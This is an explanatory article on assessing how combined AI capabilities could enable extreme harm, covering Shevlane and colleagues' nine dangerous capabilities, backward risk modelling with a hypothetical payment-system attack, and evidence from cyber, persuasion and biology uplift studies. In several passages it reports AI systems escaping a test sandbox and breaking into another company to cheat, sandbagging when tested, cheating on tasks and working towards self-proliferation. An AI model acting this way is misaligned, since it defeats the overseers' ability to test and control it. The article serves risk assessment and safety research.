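# How several AI capabilities combine into extreme risk, and how to assess the combination

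## Why extreme harm usually takes several capabilities

General-purpose AI systems, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn a wide range of skills in training. Most of these skills are useful, but some could also help a person, or the system itself, do damage on a very large scale, so developers, governments and outside evaluators test new systems for them. A high score on one such test is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because a catastrophe normally takes several abilities working together, along with materials, money, access, and someone or something that will use them to cause harm. Assessing an AI system's risk therefore requires considering these factors together.

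*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early and lasting statement of the idea that extreme harm usually takes several capabilities. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and research institutes. The paper called for developers to test both what a system can do and whether it tends to use those abilities to cause harm.

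### The basic terms

Extreme harm means damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. A war between states would qualify, as would a deliberately started epidemic that killed 50,000 people, but a fraud that emptied a few thousand bank accounts would not.

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would materially help to cause extreme harm, such as finding unknown flaws in the software that runs a power grid. Many impressive skills don't meet this definition. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A system's capability profile is the set of all its capabilities and their levels.

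Propensity is a system's tendency to use a capability in a certain way, as distinct from its ability to do so. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) measured it in *PropensityBench* by giving AI systems a task and two simulated tools that could each complete it. One tool was safe but kept returning errors. The other was harmful and came with an explicit warning against using it. The systems could operate either tool, so their choice reflected propensity rather than skill.

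Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a criminal has a coding assistant write software for breaking into a hospital's records. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The damage fell far short of extreme harm, but CSIS treats the incident as an early case of dangerous capability combined with misalignment. Danger and misalignment often occur separately. A system is dangerous but not misaligned when it obediently helps a malicious user, and one that breaks a rule while trying to be helpful may be misaligned without being dangerous.

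### Nine dangerous capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine capabilities for developers to look for:

- Cyber-offence: finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, and avoiding detection once inside.
- Deception: getting people to believe false things, and keeping track of what to withhold from them.
- Persuasion and manipulation: shaping beliefs, or getting people to do things they would not otherwise do.
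- Political strategy: the social modelling and planning by which an actor gains and uses political influence.
- Weapons acquisition: getting hold of existing weapons, or contributing to new ones.
- Long-horizon planning: making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them when obstacles appear.
- AI development: building new AI systems with dangerous capabilities, or adapting existing ones.
- Situational awareness: telling training, testing and real use apart, and knowing facts about itself and its surroundings.
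- Self-proliferation: escaping its local environment, earning money, and using it to rent computers and run many other AI systems.

Most of the listed capabilities are offensive skills, useful for exerting influence or threatening security. Situational awareness is included instead because it would help a misaligned system evade its overseers. The list omits general skills such as browsing the internet or understanding text, though nearly any harmful project would draw on them too.

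They also called the list incomplete, but most of it is still used. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, names eight of the nine capabilities in its definition of AI with dangerous capabilities. The definition omits only long-horizon planning, which is odd because planning joins the other skills into a project. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses the same risk category.

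The nine capabilities are made up of smaller skills. Self-proliferation, for example, covers breaking out, evading monitoring, earning income and running computers, and a system might manage some of these and fail at others. Counting how many of the nine a system has is therefore a poor measure of danger, which depends on whether the skills it has work together.

### Ingredients and who supplies them

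Shevlane and colleagues judge that the riskiest scenarios will combine several dangerous capabilities. For example, a misaligned system trying to escape human control might use its skill in cyber-offence to get off the computers it runs on. But without situational awareness it might make the attempt during a safety test, and if it could not deceive its overseers, they would notice its preparations. If it could not plan over long periods, it would not have arranged anywhere to run after it escaped.

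Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about loss of control in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A system would have to use several capabilities in combination, in sequence and over a long time. It would also need the propensity to use them harmfully, and people would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity. For example, a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

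*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. The car would combine high autonomy with high intelligence, but it would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it could do nothing except drive. Systems that combine autonomy, intelligence and generality are the hardest to align or control.

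The 2023 paper's diagram, reproduced for a general audience in *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), shows the combination as a set of ingredients. An ingredient is anything that a given harm requires: a capability, a material, money, access, people or a harmful aim. In the diagram, the AI system need not provide every capability. The user may already have one, and somebody can buy another from crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) or from a different AI system. The harmful aim comes from the user in misuse, from the system in misalignment, or from both.

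Two of the capabilities in the diagram are alternatives, so only one of them is needed. A single harm can therefore have several routes, each with its own requirements, and blocking one may leave another open. Some routes require few capabilities from the AI system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against treating any set of properties as a universal checklist, because people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. Some critics go further and argue that one capability can be enough.

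### Why harm on this scale is hard to cause

Intent is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Shevlane and colleagues note in a footnote that even determined terrorist groups with ample resources often fail to cause one, and much of their argument depends on this point.

The most studied case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult. It had tens of thousands of followers, received hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and recruited scientists, according to a 2026 article in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel. In March 1995, its members released nerve gas in the crowded, enclosed Tokyo subway and killed 13 people, about a thousandth of the death toll that would count as extreme.

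The cult had even less success with biological weapons, failing in ten attempts to spread them in a city, according to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that killing on that scale requires considerably more than people had assumed, since a group with money, dedicated staff and strong motivation could not do it.

The cult lacked judgement, among other things. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* traces the failures of its engineering projects to unchecked fantastical thinking, constraints imposed by its own ideology, and capricious leaders. Lists of technical requirements rarely include judgement, but a plan can fail for lack of it just as it can for lack of a material.

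Modest help with every step of a plan can be more dangerous than brilliant help with one. If a plan has ten independent steps that must all work, and a group has an 80 per cent chance at each, the whole plan has about an 11 per cent chance of working (0.8^10). Raising the chance at every step to 95 per cent raises the plan's chance to about 60 per cent. But if the group has no chance at one of the steps, the plan will fail even if the other nine stay at 95 per cent. These figures don't describe any actual plot, because real steps are not independent and a determined group can try again.

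Current AI systems can supply some of the ingredients of extreme harm but not others. CSIS points out that an AI system can write propaganda without providing an audience that trusts it. Similarly, it can explain how uranium enrichment works without providing a centrifuge. Cyberattacks take place entirely on computers, so an AI system can supply more of what they require. Aum's record is good evidence of how many things have to go right, but because it dates from the 1990s, it is much weaker evidence of how a similar group would fare with a capable AI system to find its technical mistakes. It is also unclear whether Aum's leaders would have listened to such a system.

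### The rule for a highly dangerous system

Shevlane and colleagues turned the argument into a rule of thumb. A developer should treat a system as highly dangerous if its combined capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. To deploy such a system, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the system will behave as intended.

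The rule assumes a harmful aim and does not estimate how likely one is. For misuse, this is because a developer can test a system before release but cannot test its future users, and among millions of users some will have bad intentions. For misalignment, it is because alignment is hard to measure. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment tests to be the hardest to build, because a system would have to behave well across a huge variety of situations, most of which nobody can foresee or simulate. A system's statement that it does not object to being shut down reveals little about what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it. A system with situational awareness could also behave well on purpose while being tested.

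Later measurements support them. Sehwag and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool in 15.8 per cent of cases when the tool had an alarming name and in 59.3 per cent when it had a harmless one, although the tool did the same thing and carried the same warning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79 per cent of cases under pressures such as tight deadlines or scarce resources. Both models are now old, but the problem is general. If renaming a tool can nearly quadruple a model's measured propensity for harm, a low measurement is a poor reason to trust the model. The study also found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its propensity for harm, so an assessor cannot infer one from the other.

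Methods for measuring propensity are less developed than methods for measuring capability. Researchers have formal models that separate a system's ability from the difficulty of a task, but most measures of propensity are simple averages of some bias or tendency, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

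Developers also have reason to assume a harmful aim because wrongly assuming good behaviour could lead to thousands of deaths, while wrongly assuming a harmful aim leads only to some unnecessary safeguards. The rule will therefore label some systems "highly dangerous" even though they never hurt anyone. That is tolerable so long as people understand the label to mean that a system needs safeguards, not that it is expected to cause harm.

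Developers also use the rule in reverse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes using capability tests to argue that a system lacks what misuse would require, so misuse is implausible and safeguards are unnecessary. This argument is sound only if the tests bring out everything the system can do and nobody else can easily provide the rest. Hardly any system could cause a physical catastrophe entirely alone, since software has no laboratory or raw materials. The rule is therefore not much use unless assessors ask whether a capability profile would be "sufficient" together with whatever other people and systems can readily add.

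### What the 2023 paper left open

Nobody has settled which combinations of capabilities are the worst, a question that Shevlane and colleagues left to further research. Experts still disagree about what combination or level of capabilities would allow a loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues report, and capabilities may interact in ways that researchers do not yet understand well. Testing has not helped, because existing tests of dangerous capabilities cover a single capability, or a single company's models, or yield separate results that nobody can combine into one profile, according to *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework.

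The paper also set aside two kinds of risk. Structural risks, such as an arms race that AI speeds up, depend mainly on how AI interacts with larger social, political and economic forces. Testing a system reveals little about them because much of the cause lies outside it. The other kind is incompetent performance, where a system fails at an important job, such as a medical system that recommends the wrong dose. Ordinary tests of accuracy and reliability already address this. Either kind could still be serious, and a system that passes every test for dangerous capabilities may still do harm in one of these ways.

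An assessment based on this reasoning starts with a harm and identifies everything that each route to it requires. The assessor then tests the system on each requirement separately and, where it is safe, on whole chains of steps. If the system lacks something, the assessor checks whether it could come from users, hired people, other AI systems, or the tools and permissions the system will have once deployed. The assessor also considers where a harmful aim could come from, which the rule set aside. The assessor can then estimate the risk of the combination and decide whether to release the system, restrict it or hold it back. Many companies tie this decision to capability thresholds, the levels at which they require stronger safeguards.

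## Working back from a harm to what it requires

An assessor can start with an AI system's capabilities and ask what harm they might do, or start with a harm and work back to everything it requires. Starting with capabilities tends to produce a list of impressive skills that aren't tied to any particular harm, although it is convenient because test results are usually available. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". It argues that a capability does harm only through a chain of events that also involves attackers, targets and defences.

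Engineers have long worked backwards in this way. In fault tree analysis, they begin with a failure, such as damage to a reactor core, and trace the combinations of broken parts, human errors and outside events that could cause it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large application in 1975. The method is harder to apply to AI because nobody can list everything a general-purpose system might do in the way that engineers can list a reactor's parts.

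In 2025, Meta's safety framework also started from catastrophic outcomes and mapped the causal pathways that could lead to them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The review recommended that Meta identify the individual steps of each pathway as well.

### The harm and its size

The assessor needs to state the size of the harm as a figure, because the word "catastrophic" is too vague to start from. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that two American state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply the word to risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses it for harms such as several million deaths. A group might be able to cause the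 smaller harm but not the larger one.

The assessor should also say whether the figure is for one event or a whole year. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, while the estimate they take from other researchers for global cybercrime, about $500 billion a year, is a total for many incidents. Thousands of separate frauds can cost as much as one attack on a national system, but they require quite different things.

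A hypothetical attack that stopped card payments across a large country for a month could plausibly count as extreme harm. If people there spent $10 billion a day by card, the attack would interrupt about $300 billion of purchases. The damage would be smaller, since people would pay for some things in cash and postpone others, but many shops would run out of money and many households would struggle to buy food.

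The length of the stoppage matters as much as the size of the country. Attackers might interrupt payments for an afternoon with a single lucky break-in. Stopping payments for a month would take much more preparation, because the attackers would have to outlast the efforts of banks and the government to restore service.

### The actor and what it already has

A harm that one actor could easily cause can be far beyond another's reach. CSIS describes this using ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how hard it is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, infrastructure, materials, access and staff. Most actors already have part of a ladder. An AI system can add some of the missing rungs, for instance by writing code or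 working out why something failed, but the rungs still missing matter just as much.

CSIS lists six things that a test of dangerous capabilities should measure:

- the harmful outcome, and the level at which it counts;
- the actor, and the ladder that the actor already has;
- the bottleneck that the AI system removes or weakens;
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise;
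- the human work and physical constraints that remain;
- whether the same capability also helps defenders.

Accounting for defenders can change the conclusion. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

The ladder is useful for thinking about actors, but it can't replace a list of what the harm requires. Each rung counts as progress on the ladder, even though an attack fails if any essential ingredient is missing.

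*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes actors more exactly, using six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has tiers. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. An actor can be high on one attribute and low on another. A small cell of extremists, for instance, might have little money and infrastructure but plenty of knowledge and time.

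Developers' own descriptions of the actor are often much looser. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers as they stood in April 2026. Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Google DeepMind's section on weapons referred to "low to medium resourced actors", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no actor for either weapons or cyberattacks. Zhang argues that nobody can reliably interpret a test result without knowing which actor it is about. Two companies may appear to measure the same risk while comparing their systems with different starting points.

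In misalignment, the actor is the AI system itself. Its ladder consists of its capabilities and its affordances, which are the tools, permissions, access and resources it has when deployed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that specialists call the whole activity risk modelling and usually keep the term threat modelling for cases with an adversary who intends harm.

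### Listing the ingredients

After naming the harm and the actor, the assessor lists what one route to the harm requires. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give detailed instructions for this. They define a scenario by its actor, target and type of attack. Standard cybersecurity classifications of these three yield 560 combinations, so the researchers discard implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and pick a few that represent the rest. They then start from the harmful event and break it down into the things that are necessary or sufficient for it.

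A companion study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies a simple test to each step. If failing at the step would not stop the attack, the step does not belong on the list. Five ingredients of the payment attack pass this test:

- **A way in.** The attackers can't stop a system that they can't reach.
- **Staying unnoticed.** Defenders who discover the attackers early can shut them out before payments stop.
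- **Planning over weeks.** The attackers have to prepare for a long stoppage and adapt when defenders respond.
- **Knowledge of the payment system.** Without it, they could cause faults but not a lasting national stoppage.
- **Money and accounts.** They have to pay for computers and services throughout.

An AI system might provide the skill to break in, hide and plan, along with much of the knowledge. Money and accounts have to come from somewhere else, unless the system can earn or steal the money itself. The harm also requires a harmful aim, which is assumed in this list because the rule for highly dangerous systems assumes it.

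The attack needs all five ingredients, so a risk modeller would join them with AND. They would use OR for alternatives, where any one is enough. In Anterola and colleagues' example, an attacker can get into a network by deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw. Murray and colleagues add CHOICE, for when an attacker can try only one of several options because a failed attempt would give them away. The attacker's chance of success is then lower than if they could try every option.

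Chin maps routes to harm under three headings: hazard, event and consequence. For cyberattacks, the hazard is an AI system with offensive skills, the event is an attack, and the consequence is damage such as the failure of critical infrastructure. The maps cover six kinds of risk and make it easy to see where safeguards could go. For example, a developer could limit the system's capabilities, or a government could strengthen cyber defences. Some hazards are not capabilities, such as data centres that use a lot of energy (for environmental harm) or an unstable political situation (for war between states). But the three headings alone don't show what an attacker needs to get from the hazard to the event, so the assessor still has to list those requirements.

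Sometimes nobody has described a route to a harm in enough detail to list what the route requires. Chin observes that arguments about a sudden AI takeover usually don't spell out the physical steps, and bases the map for that risk on a work of fiction. The risk could still be large, but assessors don't yet have an agreed list of requirements to test a system against.

### One AI system and four actors

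The table shows what four actors might already have if they were considering the payment attack. The entries are invented, like the attack itself.

| Ingredient | Novice | Payments expert | Criminal organisation | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way in | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staying unnoticed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planning over weeks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge of the payment system | No | Yes | No | Yes |
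| Money and accounts | No | No | Yes | Yes |

An AI system that provided only expert knowledge of payment systems would give the criminal organisation the last ingredient it needs. The novice would still lack four ingredients, and the payments expert would gain nothing. A system that was good only at breaking in and hiding would give the criminals nothing they lack, but the expert would then need only money and accounts. The state could carry out the attack without either system, although AI might let it act faster or more secretly.

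Real actors have most of the ingredients to some degree, so their tables would be less tidy. Nuclear weapons still show clearly that AI's effect depends on what an actor already has. CSIS cites research by David Allison and Stephen Herzog arguing that AI may lower technical barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear facilities. The same AI system would do little for an ordinary person, who has none of these.

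AI does not always help the weakest actors most. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, by actors ranging from hobbyists to the most capable states, and found no consistent relationship between an attacker's skill and the risk AI added, though the AI systems of late 2025 added most to the risk from amateurs who send fraudulent emails. These results are weak evidence, because AI systems playing the part of security experts produced most of the estimates, and Murray and colleagues call them illustrative. Still, they give assessors no reason to test only whether AI helps novices.

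### How finely to divide a route

A list of five ingredients is coarse, and an assessor could divide each one into many smaller steps. Murray and colleagues give several reasons to do so. Experts find small steps easier to judge because they don't have to weigh several things at once. A detailed list also shows which step is holding attackers back, and it is easier to match with existing tests, most of which measure narrow skills.

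Stopping early also has advantages. An expert who judges whether a state could get into a network draws on knowledge of many methods, including some that a detailed list would leave out. If several experts judge small steps separately, each may picture a different method, and their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen. More detail also requires more estimates. One model of attacks with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so it required 50 estimates from each expert.

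Jackson and colleagues add that the number of relationships between factors grows faster than the number of factors. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n factors, so five factors form ten pairs and ten form 45. Most current models avoid the problem by assuming that the factors are independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Workshop participants doubted that the available data could support very detailed models, which may look more accurate than they are.

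Dividing a step into parts can also make a harm look less likely than it is. Suppose an expert gives attackers a 70 per cent chance of completing a step. If the assessor divides the step into four parts and the expert gives each an 80 per cent chance, the estimate for the whole step falls to 41 per cent (0.8^4), although nothing about the attack has changed.

Murray and colleagues divide a step until an expert can estimate each part and the parts cover every way AI could affect the step. They leave a step whole if they have data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. They also avoid listing two steps that would fail for the same reason, since that would count one obstacle twice. In the cyber study, they don't divide steps at which attackers nearly always succeed, or steps whose methods are largely unknown, as is common with state attackers.

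In the payment attack, these rules favour dividing "a way in", because an AI system may be much better at finding flaws in software than at deceiving employees. Planning over weeks should probably stay whole, because dividing it would remove the difficulty of keeping a project going for a month. A system might fail at that even if it does well on every short planning task. It is generally best to start with a short list and divide an ingredient only if that would change the choice of tests or safeguards.

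### Common mistakes and their signs

Some lists include skills that no step needs, which happens easily when an assessor copies in all nine of the dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues named. Political strategy is one of the nine, but the payment attack doesn't require it. An item is unnecessary if the assessor could cross it out without making the plan fail. Unnecessary items make a harm look harder to cause than it is, because a system that lacks political strategy would seem to fall short even if it had every skill the attack needs. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their strict test also removes things that make success more likely without being essential. An assessor can keep a separate list of those.

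Other lists leave out ingredients that have nothing to do with AI. If every item is a skill that a developer could test in an AI system, something is probably missing. Meta acknowledged in its framework that the route to a catastrophe often involves "numerous external elements beyond the frontier AI model". For the payment attack, such a list would probably omit money and accounts. That omission would make an AI system look closer to sufficient for the attack than it is, and the assessor might overlook a useful safeguard, bank checks on who opens accounts.

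Mistaking one route for the only one is more dangerous, because it makes a system look safer than it is. A list of requirements that includes no alternatives may have left out other routes. Suppose tests show that an AI system can't find a way into the payment system. That blocks the route on the list, but a dishonest employee of a payment company already has a way in and much of the knowledge, and so needs less help from the AI system. Chin acknowledges that each map covers only one scenario, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of scenarios favours the kinds of attack that have happened before. According to Jackson and colleagues, many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can't show that a system is safe, though it can help people compare safeguards.

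Assessors can find some of the missing routes by also working forwards. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn that narrow threat models overlook interactions between capabilities. In their method, assessors trace routes in both directions and consider each capability, area of knowledge and affordance as a possible bottleneck. For the payment attack, an assessor might ask whether a capability not on the list, such as persuasion, opens another route. A persuasive system might talk an honest employee into helping, so persuasion belongs on the list for that route even though the original route doesn't need it.

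## Testing the parts and the whole

After listing what each route to a harm requires, an assessor has to find out which of those things the AI system can supply. Most tests measure one skill at a time because such tests are quick, cheap and safe. But the assessor can't simply add up the results, because a system may do well at every step and still fail at the whole task, and a person with excellent instructions may be unable to carry them out.

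### How assessors measure capabilities

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes several kinds of test. The simplest are sets of questions that a computer marks. Long-form tasks require extended work, such as planning an experiment. In agent tasks, the system uses tools to take a series of actions with little human direction. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the system. Uplift studies measure how much better people do with the system than with what they already had, usually the internet.

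Developers also publish scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing AI systems. These scores are a poor basis for a capability profile. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, most of them widely used, by what they test. The categories came from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Of the questions that fitted a category, an average of 61.6 per cent tested a system's tendency to make things up and 31.2 per cent tested its reliability. None tested whether a system could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

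Prandi and colleagues left out benchmarks for coding, which is part of both cyber-offence and AI development, so the gap may be smaller than they reported. They also examined only six benchmarks, and other tests exist, such as AISI's tests for self-replication. Still, an assessor who used only those six benchmarks would learn nothing about some of the capabilities that matter most for loss of control.

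Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. AISI raised one system's score on cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points just by improving its instructions and tools. The computing budget also affects scores, so a low score may only mean that the testers stopped early. A high score can mislead if the system cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities, so assessors need to check how a system got its result. Systems may also underperform when they suspect they are being tested, as Anterola and colleagues warn, which weakens the evidence from every method.

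### What current systems can do

Persuasion is one of the best-measured capabilities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

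The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can provide. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. These results don't show that AI could get an employee of a payment company to help with a crime, which is much harder than changing someone's view of a policy.

The evidence on cyber-offence is also strong. AISI gives AI systems narrow tasks, such as exploiting a weakness in a self-contained program, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the length of the tasks that leading systems could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. Mythos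 Preview always completed the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, so AISI could no longer use them to measure its limits. METR, a research nonprofit, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering.

AISI also has two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an AI system must carry out a long attack. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. But the AI systems started with access to the networks, which had no active defenders, so the ranges did not test two of the five ingredients of the payment attack: getting in and staying unnoticed.

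Most of the public evidence on weapons concerns biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. These versions exceeded all the expert scores on tests of biological knowledge. They also did well on tasks that required them to act as agents, though those results were less conclusive.

The table gives the strongest evidence for each of the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed.

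| Capability | Evidence | Source | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | A system completed a simulated 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts | AISI, May 2026 | Strong, but only for undefended networks |
| Deception | Systems told to underperform on a test can do so subtly | AISI, December 2025 | Thin: the systems were following instructions |
| Persuasion and manipulation | AI changed opinions more than champion debaters did | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Strong for text conversations |
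| Political strategy | AI can write propaganda, but influence also takes an audience | CSIS, 2026 | Very thin: an argument, not a test |
| Weapons acquisition | A system exceeded all expert scores on tests of biological knowledge | SecureBio, April 2026 | Strong for knowledge, weak for physical work |
| Long-horizon planning | The 32-step attack required sustained planning | AISI, May 2026 | Moderate: one field, and no plans lasting months |
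| AI development | The length of software tasks that systems can complete doubled about every four months | METR, cited by AISI, May 2026 | Indirect: software is only part of AI research |
| Situational awareness | An agent in an isolated test environment worked out which organisation was running it | AISI, April 2026 | Thin: a single case |
| Self-proliferation | Success on 11 simplified tasks rose from under 5 to over 60 per cent between early 2023 and summer 2025 | AISI, December 2025 | Moderate: old, and simpler than reality |

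The evidence is weakest for political strategy. Persuasion is part of it, but someone seeking power also has to choose allies, judge rivals and decide when to act, and a 14-minute conversation doesn't test those other skills.

Measures of a system's propensity to deceive are easier to find than measures of its skill at deception. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate ranged from 0.8 to 18.6 per cent across four systems added in November 2026. A system that rarely cheats might still be very good at hiding it when it does.

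Some scores also hide large differences between steps. In AISI's tests of self-replication, the best systems were good at obtaining money and computers but struggled to copy themselves onto those computers and keep access to them. The nine measurements in the table aren't all independent either, since the evidence for both cyber-offence and planning comes from the same cyber range.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

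Two biology studies show how much results on parts of a task can differ from results on the whole task. In the first, AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI systems as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

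The 4.7 figure compares odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so it does not mean that the AI group was 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20 per cent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 per cent of the AI group had. If 50 per cent of the internet group had, it would mean 82 per cent. AISI's summary of the study doesn't give either group's success rate, the number of participants or the names of the AI systems. The effect is probably real, since the whole interval is well above 1, but its practical size is unclear.

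Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, then tested people in a fully equipped laboratory. Their 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no scientific guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI systems and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The AI systems included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, all without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

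The trial had five tasks, which together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's own summary of the trial, explains that the researchers used a virus that can't reproduce by itself, for safety, and that this virus is generally easier to make than influenza. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five people without it (6.6 per cent).

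AI did help with some of the parts. Of the people with AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who got that far was larger in the AI group. Combining the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. But the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even lowered the chance of success.

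The two studies are compatible because writing a protocol and carrying it out are different tasks. The trial's 95 per cent confidence interval for completing all three central tasks runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. When success is this rare, odds and probabilities are nearly the same, so an effect here as large as the odds ratio of 4.7 that AISI found for writing is unlikely.

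Differences between AI systems probably don't explain the gap. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices did biology tasks on computers, with access to AI systems of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. Similar AI systems therefore helped novices a great deal with computer tasks and much less, if at all, with laboratory work.

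One likely reason is that laboratory work requires manual skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people. Participants in the larger trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system, perhaps because videos let them watch someone do the work. Novices are also poorly equipped to notice when an AI system is wrong. The systems often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, so although participants with AI ordered materials sooner, they chose the right ones no more often than those without it.

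The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group completed the central tasks. Its researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete them. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completion, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Earlier laboratory studies were far smaller, with eight or ten participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

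The trial did not test the full chain of steps from end to end either. Participants did the tasks separately and did not have to combine them into one project, obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The DNA assembly was also simpler than usual. Although this made the work easier than a real project, about 94 per cent of participants failed to complete it.

### What newer systems may change

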